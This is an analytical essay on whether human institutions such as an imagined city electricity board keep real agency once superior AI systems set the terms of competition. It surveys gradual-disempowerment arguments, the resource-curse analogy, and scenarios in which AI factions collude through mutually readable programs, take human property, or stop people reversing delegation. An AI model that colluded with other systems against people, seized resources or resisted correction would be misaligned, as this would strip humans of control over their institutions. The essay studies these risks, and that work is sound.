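# Whether humans can keep control of their institutions when superior AI systems set the terms of competition

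## What it means to have agency only by permission

People run most of public life through institutions such as parliaments, courts, companies, unions and city boards. *Institutional agency* is the ability of these institutions to choose between real alternatives and make their choices hold. Researchers in AI safety and governance have begun to ask what would happen to that ability if AI systems outperformed people at work, strategy, negotiation and government. Human plans would then succeed only if the strongest AI systems, or some group of them, allowed it. Parliaments could still sit and shareholders could still vote, but it is an open question whether either could decide anything.

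Superior AI systems do not yet set the terms of competition. Arguments about a world where they do rest on theory, historical comparison and measurements of today's weaker systems, and none of these can substitute for the others. Loose vocabulary makes the arguments harder to assess. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw, because nobody can reliably win one.

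We can test an institution's agency by asking whether it could have chosen otherwise and whether that choice would have held. The answers can differ from one matter to the next because, as Chin and colleagues stress, control always belongs to a particular actor at a particular level. For example, a ministry may firmly control school lunches but have no control over the currency.

### The electricity authority

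Imagine a city whose electricity authority, an elected board of seven, divides 1,000 megawatts between homes and data centres. On the coldest evenings the homes need 600. The data centres would happily take 550. AI systems run the firms that operate the grid, and the same firms own most of the data centres, which they could move to another city within a year or so. (The city and its numbers are inventions.)

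The board's control is strongest when it chooses the goal. It decides that no household goes cold, accepts the lost revenue, and leaves the operators to work out the schedule, a detail it never cared about. It could have decided the reverse, and when the cold evening comes, the homes get their 600 megawatts.

Choosing from a menu that others have set is a weaker form of agency. Suppose the operators submit three plans, which leave the homes 550, 520 or 490 megawatts. The board debates and picks 550. It never sees a plan with 600, because the planning software scored that plan as unstable and nobody on the board can check the score. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) distinguishes such selection from "opting", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for facing a transformative and often irreversible decision with full awareness of the life one is giving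 up. The paper argues that AI can preserve the outward signs of opting while reducing it to selection among arranged options, even when there are many. Ten plans between 490 and 550 would therefore give the board little more control than three.

A weaker form of agency is ratifying what is already settled. In this version, the operators have signed ten-year supply contracts and programmed the grid before the board meets. The board has formal authority and votes yes, but the power would have flowed the same way if it had voted no. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), AI systems that structure the choices open to institutions function as decision-makers "even when humans formally retain final authority".

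An observer in the public gallery would struggle to tell these meetings apart, because each has an agenda, a debate and a recorded vote. They differ in what would have happened if the board had voted differently, and the best evidence of that comes from occasions when a board tries something the stronger parties dislike.

Suppose the board rejects the menu and votes to give the homes 600 megawatts. The firms announce that they will leave. The city would lose its largest taxpayers and the only operators who understand the grid, so within months the board reverses itself. The board was able to make a different choice, but it could not sustain it.

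Political scientists have long debated a human version of this threat. The theory of "structural dependence" holds that every government under capitalism must respect the essential claims of those who own productive wealth, since owners can stop investing. Przeworski and Wallerstein modeled this theory formally in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and concluded that it is false "in a static sense", because with the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (1992), Swank examined data from 16 affluent democracies between 1965 and 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes, more so during economic crises, but the effect was relatively small and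 governments kept room to choose.

This is some comfort for the city, though threats to leave are more serious there. The city's firms can withhold investment, as the owners in those democracies could, but they can also stop running the grid, and a well-designed tax schedule would not give the city another operator.

### Agency that others can withdraw

Suppose instead that the board votes for the homes and the firms stay because they lose little by complying. The homes are warm, and on this year's evidence the board passes both tests. But it passes only because the firms did not object, and next year they may. The board has *conditional agency*, which is agency that lasts only while more powerful parties permit the strategies it depends on.

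Republicanism, as revived by Philip Pettit, is the philosophical tradition with the most to offer here. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. It doesn't have to use that capacity, just as a rider who lets a bridled horse wander where it likes still has the reins. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same idea to AI: people can live mostly uninterrupted lives and still be unfree, because they remain subject to someone else's jurisdiction.

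Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would not be free under a superintelligent system (one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain), even if it were kind. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks much of the safety literature misses the point by asking how to make sure the owner is kind, since the pets of kind owners are still pets. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that the powerful must justify their actions to those affected, who can check them if the justification fails. The final check on a government is overthrow, which a superintelligent system would by assumption be able to defeat.

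Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that God, on most philosophical conceptions, would also have an unchecked capacity to interfere in human choices, so anyone who would like God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. This is a good reply to the claim that we should never want such a being around, but it gives no reason to doubt that the board acts by permission. Luck and Sparrow can agree on that and still disagree about how bad it is.

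A more ordinary worry about the concept is that nearly every institution acts by somebody's permission. A real city board exists under a statute that a legislature could repeal tomorrow. But the board has recourse, because the legislature has to give reasons, courts can review what it does, and voters can remove it. Similar checks let democracies hand control of interest rates to a central bank without losing their agency. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that such delegation works because the principal (the party that delegates) can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the power back. All of this depends on the two sides having roughly comparable understanding. When the agent understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent, the agent may end up controlling the principal.

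Rost examines a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six conditions, including accountability and the possibility of correction or shutdown, and finds structural failures on four. He also finds that checks which normally back one another up start to fail together, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight. His analysis is conceptual rather than empirical, but it suggests checking whether the city's board could notice bad service and whether it could dismiss the operator without interrupting that service.

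Delegation by itself is therefore no evidence of lost agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that people may hand over a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that because humans are selfish and often incompetent, handing decisions to *aligned AI* (AI that tries to do what the people it acts for want) could increase their effective control of a situation. That seems right for the board that chose the goal and delegated the schedule, since seven amateurs operating the switches would have kept the homes warm less reliably. The claim becomes less convincing as the board loses the means to tell whether the operator is still aligned.

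### Power to and power over

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) shows that people do not necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it, because "power" has two meanings. *Power-to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. *Power-over* is the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over is not always objectionable, since a basketball coach has plenty of it over a consenting team. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination", which by definition has a victim. Gaining power-to need not harm anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by getting rich and also leaves other people more capable than before.

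The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals, because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. Showing that people become powerless when AI systems become powerful therefore requires more premises, which Bales tries to identify.

One route is that AI systems acquire power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that a weak system cannot impose itself, while a very strong one may gain nothing from human work and face no threat from human anger. Only systems in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two would have both the ability and a reason to rule people, and it's unclear whether that zone exists.

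The other route runs through resources and needs no such zone. If the city's data centres build their own power station, their power-to grows and no household loses anything. If they instead buy the last 200 megawatts on a fixed grid, some household loses its heating, although nobody gave it an order. Bales thinks the danger is greatest if some AI systems have goals so large in scale and duration that more resources always help. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and get substantial power, and he regards the existing case for the strong claims behind radical disempowerment as speculative.

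Bales distinguishes two further harms that matter for institutions. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build decent day-to-day lives. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement can occur without incapacitation. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

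### Being safe and being in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction in economic terms. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If it drifted towards zero while people lived comfortably on capital income or state payments, growth would look excellent, but AI systems would make more and more of the decisions about where resources go. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich on paper. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive.

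The electricity authority could lose out in two ways. The data centres might add 9,000 megawatts of their own while homes keep their 600 at a low price, leaving the board no say in how the other nine tenths of the city's power is used. Or the data centres might outbid households, so that even people with good pensions can't afford heating.

Safety depends on what happens to people, whereas being in charge depends on whose choices made it happen. A board with full control can still vote for a policy that blacks out the city, and residents may have the warmest homes in the country under a board that controls nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore list permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe separate from extinction and collapse, and one that could coexist with survival and prosperity. Over a single winter, warm homes may be what matters. But safety without control lasts only as long as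 the stronger parties have reasons to provide it, and residents can't give them new reasons once the old ones no longer apply.

### Who the stronger parties would be

An *AI faction* is one or more AI systems that act towards shared ends and bargain or compete as a unit, with or without human owners or allies. The definition does not require consciousness. Chin and colleagues use "entity" for any person, company, AI system or combination of these that can set goals, in the same functional sense in which a corporation "wants" profit. Copies of one model would belong to rival factions if they worked for rival firms, and quite different models could form a single faction. The rules among a faction's members also matter. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that agents with unchanged individual abilities may develop different collective capabilities and patterns of alignment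 under different institutional rules.

Factions come in three kinds, and they pose different problems for the board:

- **AI systems with human owners.** The grid operator's shareholders can replace its software or order it to accept the board's vote. The board is really bargaining with those shareholders, who have an unusually able negotiator.
- **Mixed human and AI coalitions.** A data-centre operator, a construction union and two board members join forces to get the 490-megawatt plan through. The humans in the coalition contribute votes and legal standing, and they expect something in return.
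- **AI systems acting for themselves.** No shareholder can recall the operator, which holds its own accounts and pursues its own ends.

In late 2026, AI systems with human owners clearly exist, though few resemble a bargaining bloc. Companies deploy agents that write code and deal with customers, sometimes badly; Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that granted discounts against company policy. Mixed coalitions exist in an early form, as people who work and compete with the help of AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will face such human-AI teams before they compete directly with autonomous agents. A faction of AI systems acting for themselves is best treated as a hypothesis for now. Agents do take actions that their operators never wanted, and may even coordinate in doing so, but that falls short of a group that keeps its own resources and holds a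 bargaining position over time.

### Five views

Writers who accept the premise of superior AI disagree about what would happen to human institutions. Under two of the main views, people would lose their agency, and under three they could keep some of it.

- Competition alone removes people from their institutions, because organisations that replace human work and judgement outgrow those that do not (the process known as gradual disempowerment).
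- AI systems would agree terms among themselves and leave people out, because people would have too little to offer or to threaten.
- AI systems have reason to uphold human law and property, because they too need settled rules for dealing with one another.
- People can gain from rivalry between AI factions, because a faction that needs one more ally has to offer that ally something.
- People can compete through AI systems of their own, which would plan and bargain for them about as well as any rival's systems could.

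## The view that competition alone removes people from their institutions

People could lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms, governments and audiences could give up control through a long run of separate decisions, each sensible at the time. A company might replace its planners because software plans better. A ministry might let a model draft its regulations because the drafts are good and arrive overnight. Together, such decisions would produce gradual disempowerment across the economy, the state and culture.

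The argument doesn't depend on AI systems disobeying anyone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, told a podcast run by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that societies could drift towards outcomes nobody wants even if AI systems faithfully serve particular people or groups. Kulveit and colleagues also published the argument as a position paper at a leading machine learning conference in July 2025. Position papers need not report experiments, so the strength of this one depends on its premises.

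### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the reasons economies and states serve people fairly well today. People put explicit pressure on them by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. There is also implicit pressure, because institutions need human work and thought to function and so have to keep people alive, reasonably educated and more or less cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

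In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. The figures overlap, since wages pay for much of what households buy. If wages fell towards zero, people without other income would also lose much of their influence over what firms produce.

The explicit means depend on the implicit ones. If 400 engineers run the electricity authority's city grid, a strike forces the operators to settle within days. Once software runs the grid, the engineers still have the legal right to strike, but they could walk out for a year and the power would stay on. Votes are more durable, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But a vote takes effect only if officials, police and taxpayers act on it, and so far nearly all of them have been people.

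### What competition adds

Duvenaud thinks that competition would make it very hard for people to keep human managers and officials and accept the disadvantages, even in a society where everyone loves humans and would prefer to empower them. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon is risking its patients' lives. He compares this to letting a child do the surgery on Take Your Kid to Work Day.

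Economists' standard objection to the idea that people will become unemployable is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, people can still earn something by doing the work where the machines' lead is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could exceed the value of their work. He says firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

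A small disadvantage is enough if it lasts. In a hypothetical example, two grid operators start out the same size. One has a human manager approve every major decision and grows by 7 percent a year, while the other skips this step and grows by 10 percent. After 25 years, the first firm is more than five times its original size, but its share of their combined business has fallen from a half to a third. This happens without anyone attacking the firm, and its managers can report growth every year.

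Much of this picture comes from two older stories. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to make it far easier to pursue what people can measure than what they want. In his scenario, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors in ever more profitable companies try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Some states slow down and "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

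Christiano was describing a world that had failed to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story begins with software that helps managers run companies. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and utilities, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts can't help much, because cheap and plentiful goods don't count as harm under a legal standard based on consumer welfare. In the end the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

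Critch then retells the story twice, with the same ending. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in the other banks automate to keep up. He calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter which people, firms or machines carry out each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant gets there no matter who is in front. If he is right, reforming or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

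Christiano objected that competition forces firms to produce and reinvest but does not determine what anyone does with the proceeds. He said a company whose AI managers are loyal to its owners could automate everything, keep up with its rivals and still use its wealth as the owners direct. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to act too fast for such conversations, because other boards had done the same. He added that every board would wish they could all slow down together.

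Much of this disagreement is about whether keeping people in charge sets an institution back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose the careful grid operator starts out the same size as its rival, loses a tenth of its size while it works out how to keep control of its software, then grows as fast as its rival. It holds 47 percent of their combined business indefinitely. If it instead grows more slowly than its rival every year, its share shrinks towards zero. The competition argument depends on this yearly slowdown, which neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues have measured. This is probably the argument's weakest step.

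### How losses spread

When one part of society lets people down, they usually turn to another. Workers whose employers treat them badly go to their representatives, and voters whom the government ignores go to the press. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these remedies could fail together. Companies that earn most of the money can use it to influence policy and get rules that help them earn more. Economic power also shapes the stories people tell about their society, which affect what they demand from politics.

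The cultural part of the argument is the least familiar. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough and partly critical notes, endorses one claim from it, that past cultures could evolve only in ways that kept people economically productive, and so alive. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex, and that no longer exists. If AI did the work, a society could adopt customs that were terrible for its members without becoming any poorer. AI systems that mostly talk to one another might also develop norms with little human input.

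But when people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, this needn't weaken their influence over the other two. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and they have much more free time. Duvenaud expects many of them to become something like full-time activists, because state payments would be their only income and politics the only way to increase it. He thinks this would make politics so unstable that governments would find ways to sideline their citizens. The activism might equally produce governments that tax AI companies heavily and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that losses of influence could reinforce one another, but they don't show that they would.

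### Why a state would need its citizens less

A government funded by income tax gains when it educates its citizens, keeps them healthy and protects their property, and it loses when they emigrate or stop working. If nearly all its revenue came from a few companies running AI systems, a new school would increase its spending but not its revenue. Duvenaud argues that Western states treated people well over the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the most effective way to achieve growth.

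That reading omits the rights people won by rebelling, or by frightening rulers who had seen a neighbouring king beheaded. But rebellion also depends on human participation, because rulers have needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces would weaken that check. Christiano describes a related danger for rulers, who might one day give an order to an automated army and find that it has no effect. They would then, like the citizens, hold authority in name only.

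People's loss of control over the law could be harder to notice. If AI systems draft the statutes, argue the cases and settle most disputes, the legal system may become too complicated for people to follow. Citizens would then need AI to find out what their rights were. The country could still hold elections on schedule, and the winners would take office. But they would have less reason to worry about voters between elections, and the army and civil service would have fewer people who might object if they cancelled the next one.

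### What happened in states that live on oil

Some governments already earn much of their money with little help from their people. Rudolf Laine argued in December 2024 that AI able to replace human labour would reduce society's incentive to care about people and entrench whoever already held power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago named the problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and serve their people badly. Drago and Laine (2025) then developed the comparison in a series of essays with the same title.

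Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies pushed the OECD figure up to such levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse was setting in.

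Political scientists disagree about how strong the original resource curse is. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. His evidence suggested that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

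Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They argued that comparing Kuwait with Denmark confuses the effect of oil with the effects of the countries' other differences. They instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm appears from about the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the harm depends heavily on who collects the money. Private companies collect the profits from AI today, so a government could become independent of its citizens only by taxing or owning those companies.

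Oil states also vary widely in how their people fare. Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person in the two decades to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. They argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly all opposition early and put it down with drones.

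Norway fared better. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its national oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per resident. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

The oil record gives the argument some support, mainly for countries whose institutions were weak to begin with. The record may understate the danger from AI, because no country has yet had a source of income that could also do the work of its civil service and army. Oil states still need human clerks, soldiers and police, and even Norway needs its people for nearly everything except the oil.

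### Whether people would see it coming

Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is AI advisers that are loyal to their users. Citizens could ask which policies would leave them powerless in twenty years, and vote accordingly. But he worries that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as when countries foresee a world war and their efforts to prevent it make matters worse. He also worries that governments may not allow citizens to have fully loyal AI. Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but a government could also ban it from helping them organise an effective protest. The state would then have systems that do whatever it says, while everyone else had "hobbled civilian versions".

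The worry that officials will withhold loyal AI from the public is serious, but in that case some people would have taken power from others, and competition alone would not be to blame. The coordination problem fits the original argument better. On that problem, Duvenaud concedes that loyal AI would also help people see what was happening and coordinate, and he says it's not at all clear which force would win. He still puts the probability that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, which is a personal estimate and not a result of the paper's argument.

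### Whether voters could act in time

Voters could act while they still had influence. They could require human judges, limit what software may decide, or tax AI profits and distribute the money. Defenders of the competition argument reply that a country that did this would put itself at a disadvantage. In one version of Critch's story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then relax their rules too or fall behind.

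The historical evidence for such pressure, including Swank's data on affluent democracies, is weaker than the story suggests. But those governments had bargaining power because companies needed their countries' workers and customers. A fully automated company could leave without losing either. Military competition is probably harder to resist than economic competition, since a country may accept being a tenth poorer than its neighbour but not being defenceless.

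The time to prevent this is also limited. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from reversing course. Counting AIs as "people", he said that almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the reversal. Voters would therefore have to act while AI was still mostly bringing them cheaper goods and better services, when few of them would see a reason to. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi accepts the danger and says he knows of no good proposed solution.

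### Whether slow adoption would help

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this debate assumes implausibly fast change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that organisations adopt new technology only as fast as people can change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to spend more and more of their working time directing and checking AI systems. On this view, institutions would have many chances to correct mistakes, and a reckless rival couldn't get far ahead because it would face most of the same obstacles.

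Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, treats slow adoption of AI as a delay in replacing people. Eventually businesses will redesign their factories and offices around AI, and people might then only slow the work down and introduce errors. New companies could reach that point sooner because they have no old factories to rebuild. This seems right, but a delay of several decades would greatly help institutions that used it well.

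Nobody knows how long the delay would be. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a society in which crises crowd out long-term planning and governments lose the ability to question AI recommendations. In the simulation, human capacity falls beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with countermeasures. These numbers result from the feedback loops Sahoo built into the equations rather than from observations of any government, so they aren't evidence about the real timetable.

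*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. One reason to doubt this is that AI progress needs chip factories, power stations and courts that enforce contracts, and for now all of these need people. If institutions decayed early enough, progress might stall before AI could replace the people who run them. This would be a bad way to avoid replacement, but it would interrupt the smooth path that the argument describes.

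### Whether it would be cheap to keep people comfortable

If economic output grew a hundredfold, about 1 percent of it would be enough to keep everyone at today's standard of living. A company or country that paid this cost would be at little disadvantage against its rivals.

The cost might be higher than this arithmetic suggests, because people need land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. It would also be highest during the transition, before output had greatly increased. An investor choosing between two similar companies would then prefer the one with no salaries to pay. Duvenaud also worries about the politics, because the resources that support one human might run a great many digital minds. Some people could come to regard those minds as more deserving, and spending so much on "legacy" humans might start to look irresponsible.

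Even so, the objection seriously weakens the prediction that people would end up destitute, but has much less force against the argument that they would lose influence, since whoever paid the allowance could reduce it. Shares or other property would give people a firmer claim to income, if courts still enforced it.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

AI companies had delegated some of their most skilled work to AI by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

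Most other companies were moving more slowly. According to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same survey question. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the 78 percent of firms that still didn't use it, while someone more worried could cite Anthropic, where the change took half a year.

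Neither figure measures institutional control. A firm counts as a user whether it drafts emails with a chatbot or lets software set its prices. At Anthropic, a model might lead a research project while managers choose the goal, reject results they don't trust and cancel the project if they change their minds. Those managers would be as much in charge as the electricity board that set the goal and delegated the schedule. But the figure would still be 26 percent if the managers were approving plans they no longer understood.

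Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that come closer. They would track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money the systems spend without supervision, how complex legislation has become and whether democratic pressure still changes policy. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish limited human influence at one moment from a high probability of losing it permanently. Telling these apart requires finding out whether people can take a task back. A company could test this by running one department without its AI systems for a month and recording the cost.

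## The view that AI systems would agree terms among themselves and leave people out

Under the competition argument, AI systems could displace people without ever dealing with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, worry about agreements among AI systems. They argue that these systems could respect one another's property and still take what humans own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the hope that a world of many powerful AI systems would need property, contracts and courts, and that these would protect humans too.

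They aren't sure that several systems of comparable power would exist. One might get so far ahead that it became a *singleton*, a single agent or bloc with no effective rival. They call this question hard to settle. Their argument about law concerns the other case, in which several AI factions coexist and want rules.

### The city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it, and they own most of the property. The law requires the human residents to obey the mice and to use the property for the mice's benefit.

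The two writers predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the power. They grant that this isn't certain, and they don't claim to know when the revolution would come or what government would follow. But the arrangement is so unbalanced that almost any change would shift power toward the humans.

If mice owned property in a human city, the humans could take it and get rid of the mice without giving up law among themselves. They could go on registering deeds and suing one another, and nobody would fear for their own house. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a farmer whose neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking eggs from a hen. An AI faction might likewise keep a good reputation among other factions while taking whatever it liked from people. Two factions dividing up a region could promise never to touch each other's things without negotiating a trade, and neither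 would have any reason to add to the agreement that most of the region belongs to humans.

This view has some historical support. People never gave dodos property rights, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property rights of people from other cultures.

The law protects some owners who can't defend themselves. For example, a two-year-old can inherit a shipping company and still own it at twenty. But adults care about children, and every adult was once a child. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably group the heir with the pets and ecosystems that human law also protects, because in each case the protection depends on what the stronger party happens to value.

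### Three ways for AI systems to trust one another

Yudkowsky and Soares name three ways to build trust that AI systems could have and people lack. These might make a deal between AI factions more reliable than treaties, which human states often break.

AI factions might inspect each other's minds to see whether a partner would steal, instead of guessing from its past behaviour. If the minds were too hard to read, the systems might redesign themselves so that others could verify that they were trustworthy. Or two factions might supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted to represent their joint interests, and hand matters over to it.

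Joint construction of a common successor would change the most for everyone else. Once two rivals had handed their affairs to it, they would no longer compete, and anyone who had hoped to play one against the other would face a single power.

### A deal between programs that can read each other

Game theorists worked out a simple version of mind inspection long before anyone could try it. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how two selfish parties could cooperate in a single encounter if each could read the other's instructions.

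Suppose two AI factions, North and South, share a region's computing capacity. Each must decide once, at the same moment, whether to keep a truce or raid the other's machines. The table shows what each would end up with, in invented units.

| | South keeps the truce | South raids |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the truce** | North 3, South 3 | North 0, South 5 |
| **North raids** | North 5, South 0 | North 1, South 1 |

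North gets more by raiding, whatever South does. Raiding gets it 5 instead of 3 if South keeps the truce, and 1 instead of 0 if South raids. South faces the same choice, so both raid and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by keeping the truce. This is called a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because the players never meet again and so can't punish a betrayal.

In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each player submits a computer program that picks the player's move, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose North submits a program that keeps the truce if the other program is identical to it and raids otherwise. If South submits the same text, both programs find a match and keep the truce, and both sides get 3.

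If South switches to a different program, the comparison fails and North's program raids. South then gets 1 if its new program raids and 0 if it doesn't, both worse than the 3 it gets under the truce. The same is true for North. Since neither can gain by switching, the pair of programs is an equilibrium, and the truce holds without a court to enforce it or future dealings to protect. This works because a program can be both run as instructions and read as a file, as John von Neumann explained in the 1940s.

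Reading each other's programs makes a truce possible but doesn't guarantee one. If South hands in a program that always raids, North can't get more than 1, so mutual raiding is also an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, for any number of players. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it however well it responds. Programs that read one another can sustain any outcome the players' moves could produce, random moves included, as long as every player gets at least its floor. In the truce game the floor is 1, so one possible outcome is that North always keeps the truce while South tosses a coin and raids on heads. North then averages 1.5, which is a bad deal but above its floor, and South averages 4. Reading each other's code doesn't determine which outcome the factions get, so they would still have to bargain over which programs to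 hand in.

The result doesn't protect anyone who isn't a player. If "keeping the truce" meant two suppliers both charging households a high price, the same program would hold a cartel together, and the households' losses wouldn't appear in the table.

Making people players would give them only limited protection. If North and South could cut off a city's homes whatever its electricity board did, the board's floor would be zero, and a bargain that left the homes with nothing would satisfy the theorem. The proof also covers only a player who deviates alone. If North and South switched to new programs together, the board's program might have no way to make them worse off for it.

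### Why people could not sign

The players in Tennenholtz's paper are people. His programs act for human users, much as eBay's simple proxies bid for buyers, and in his example two programmers decide whether to let others use their disk space. The electricity board could make a similar deal by connecting its switches to a ten-line program, publishing the text and letting North check it, since comparing two files takes no great intelligence.

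A deal becomes hard to verify when that requires checking a mind. The board would have to examine the systems that run North and South and judge whether they would honour the deal in situations nobody had listed. North would have to make the same judgement about the board, but nobody can directly inspect the brains of its seven members, and an election might replace all seven in the spring.

People would find it even harder to help an AI faction build a successor that both sides trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans invited to do so couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. Some minds may be good enough at spotting swindlers to join such deals, but Yudkowsky and Soares think human minds are extremely unlikely to be among them. They also think it's unrealistic to enhance people until they can compete with superintelligent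 systems, unless AI development slows down first.

People could use their own AI systems to read the code, but they would then need a way to check those systems. These problems matter little for small deals with simple moves. People would be left out mainly from agreements about how powerful minds will behave over many years, the agreements most likely to determine who owns what.

### Secrets, broken promises and opaque minds

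Guive Assadi thinks this view overestimates how well AI systems would cooperate with each other. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In *The case for AI property rights*, he mainly argues for giving AI systems property rights, but his replies about coordination can be judged separately.

Assadi argues that very intelligent parties would not always find a deal, because bargaining theory identifies two obstacles that can prevent even fully rational parties from agreeing.

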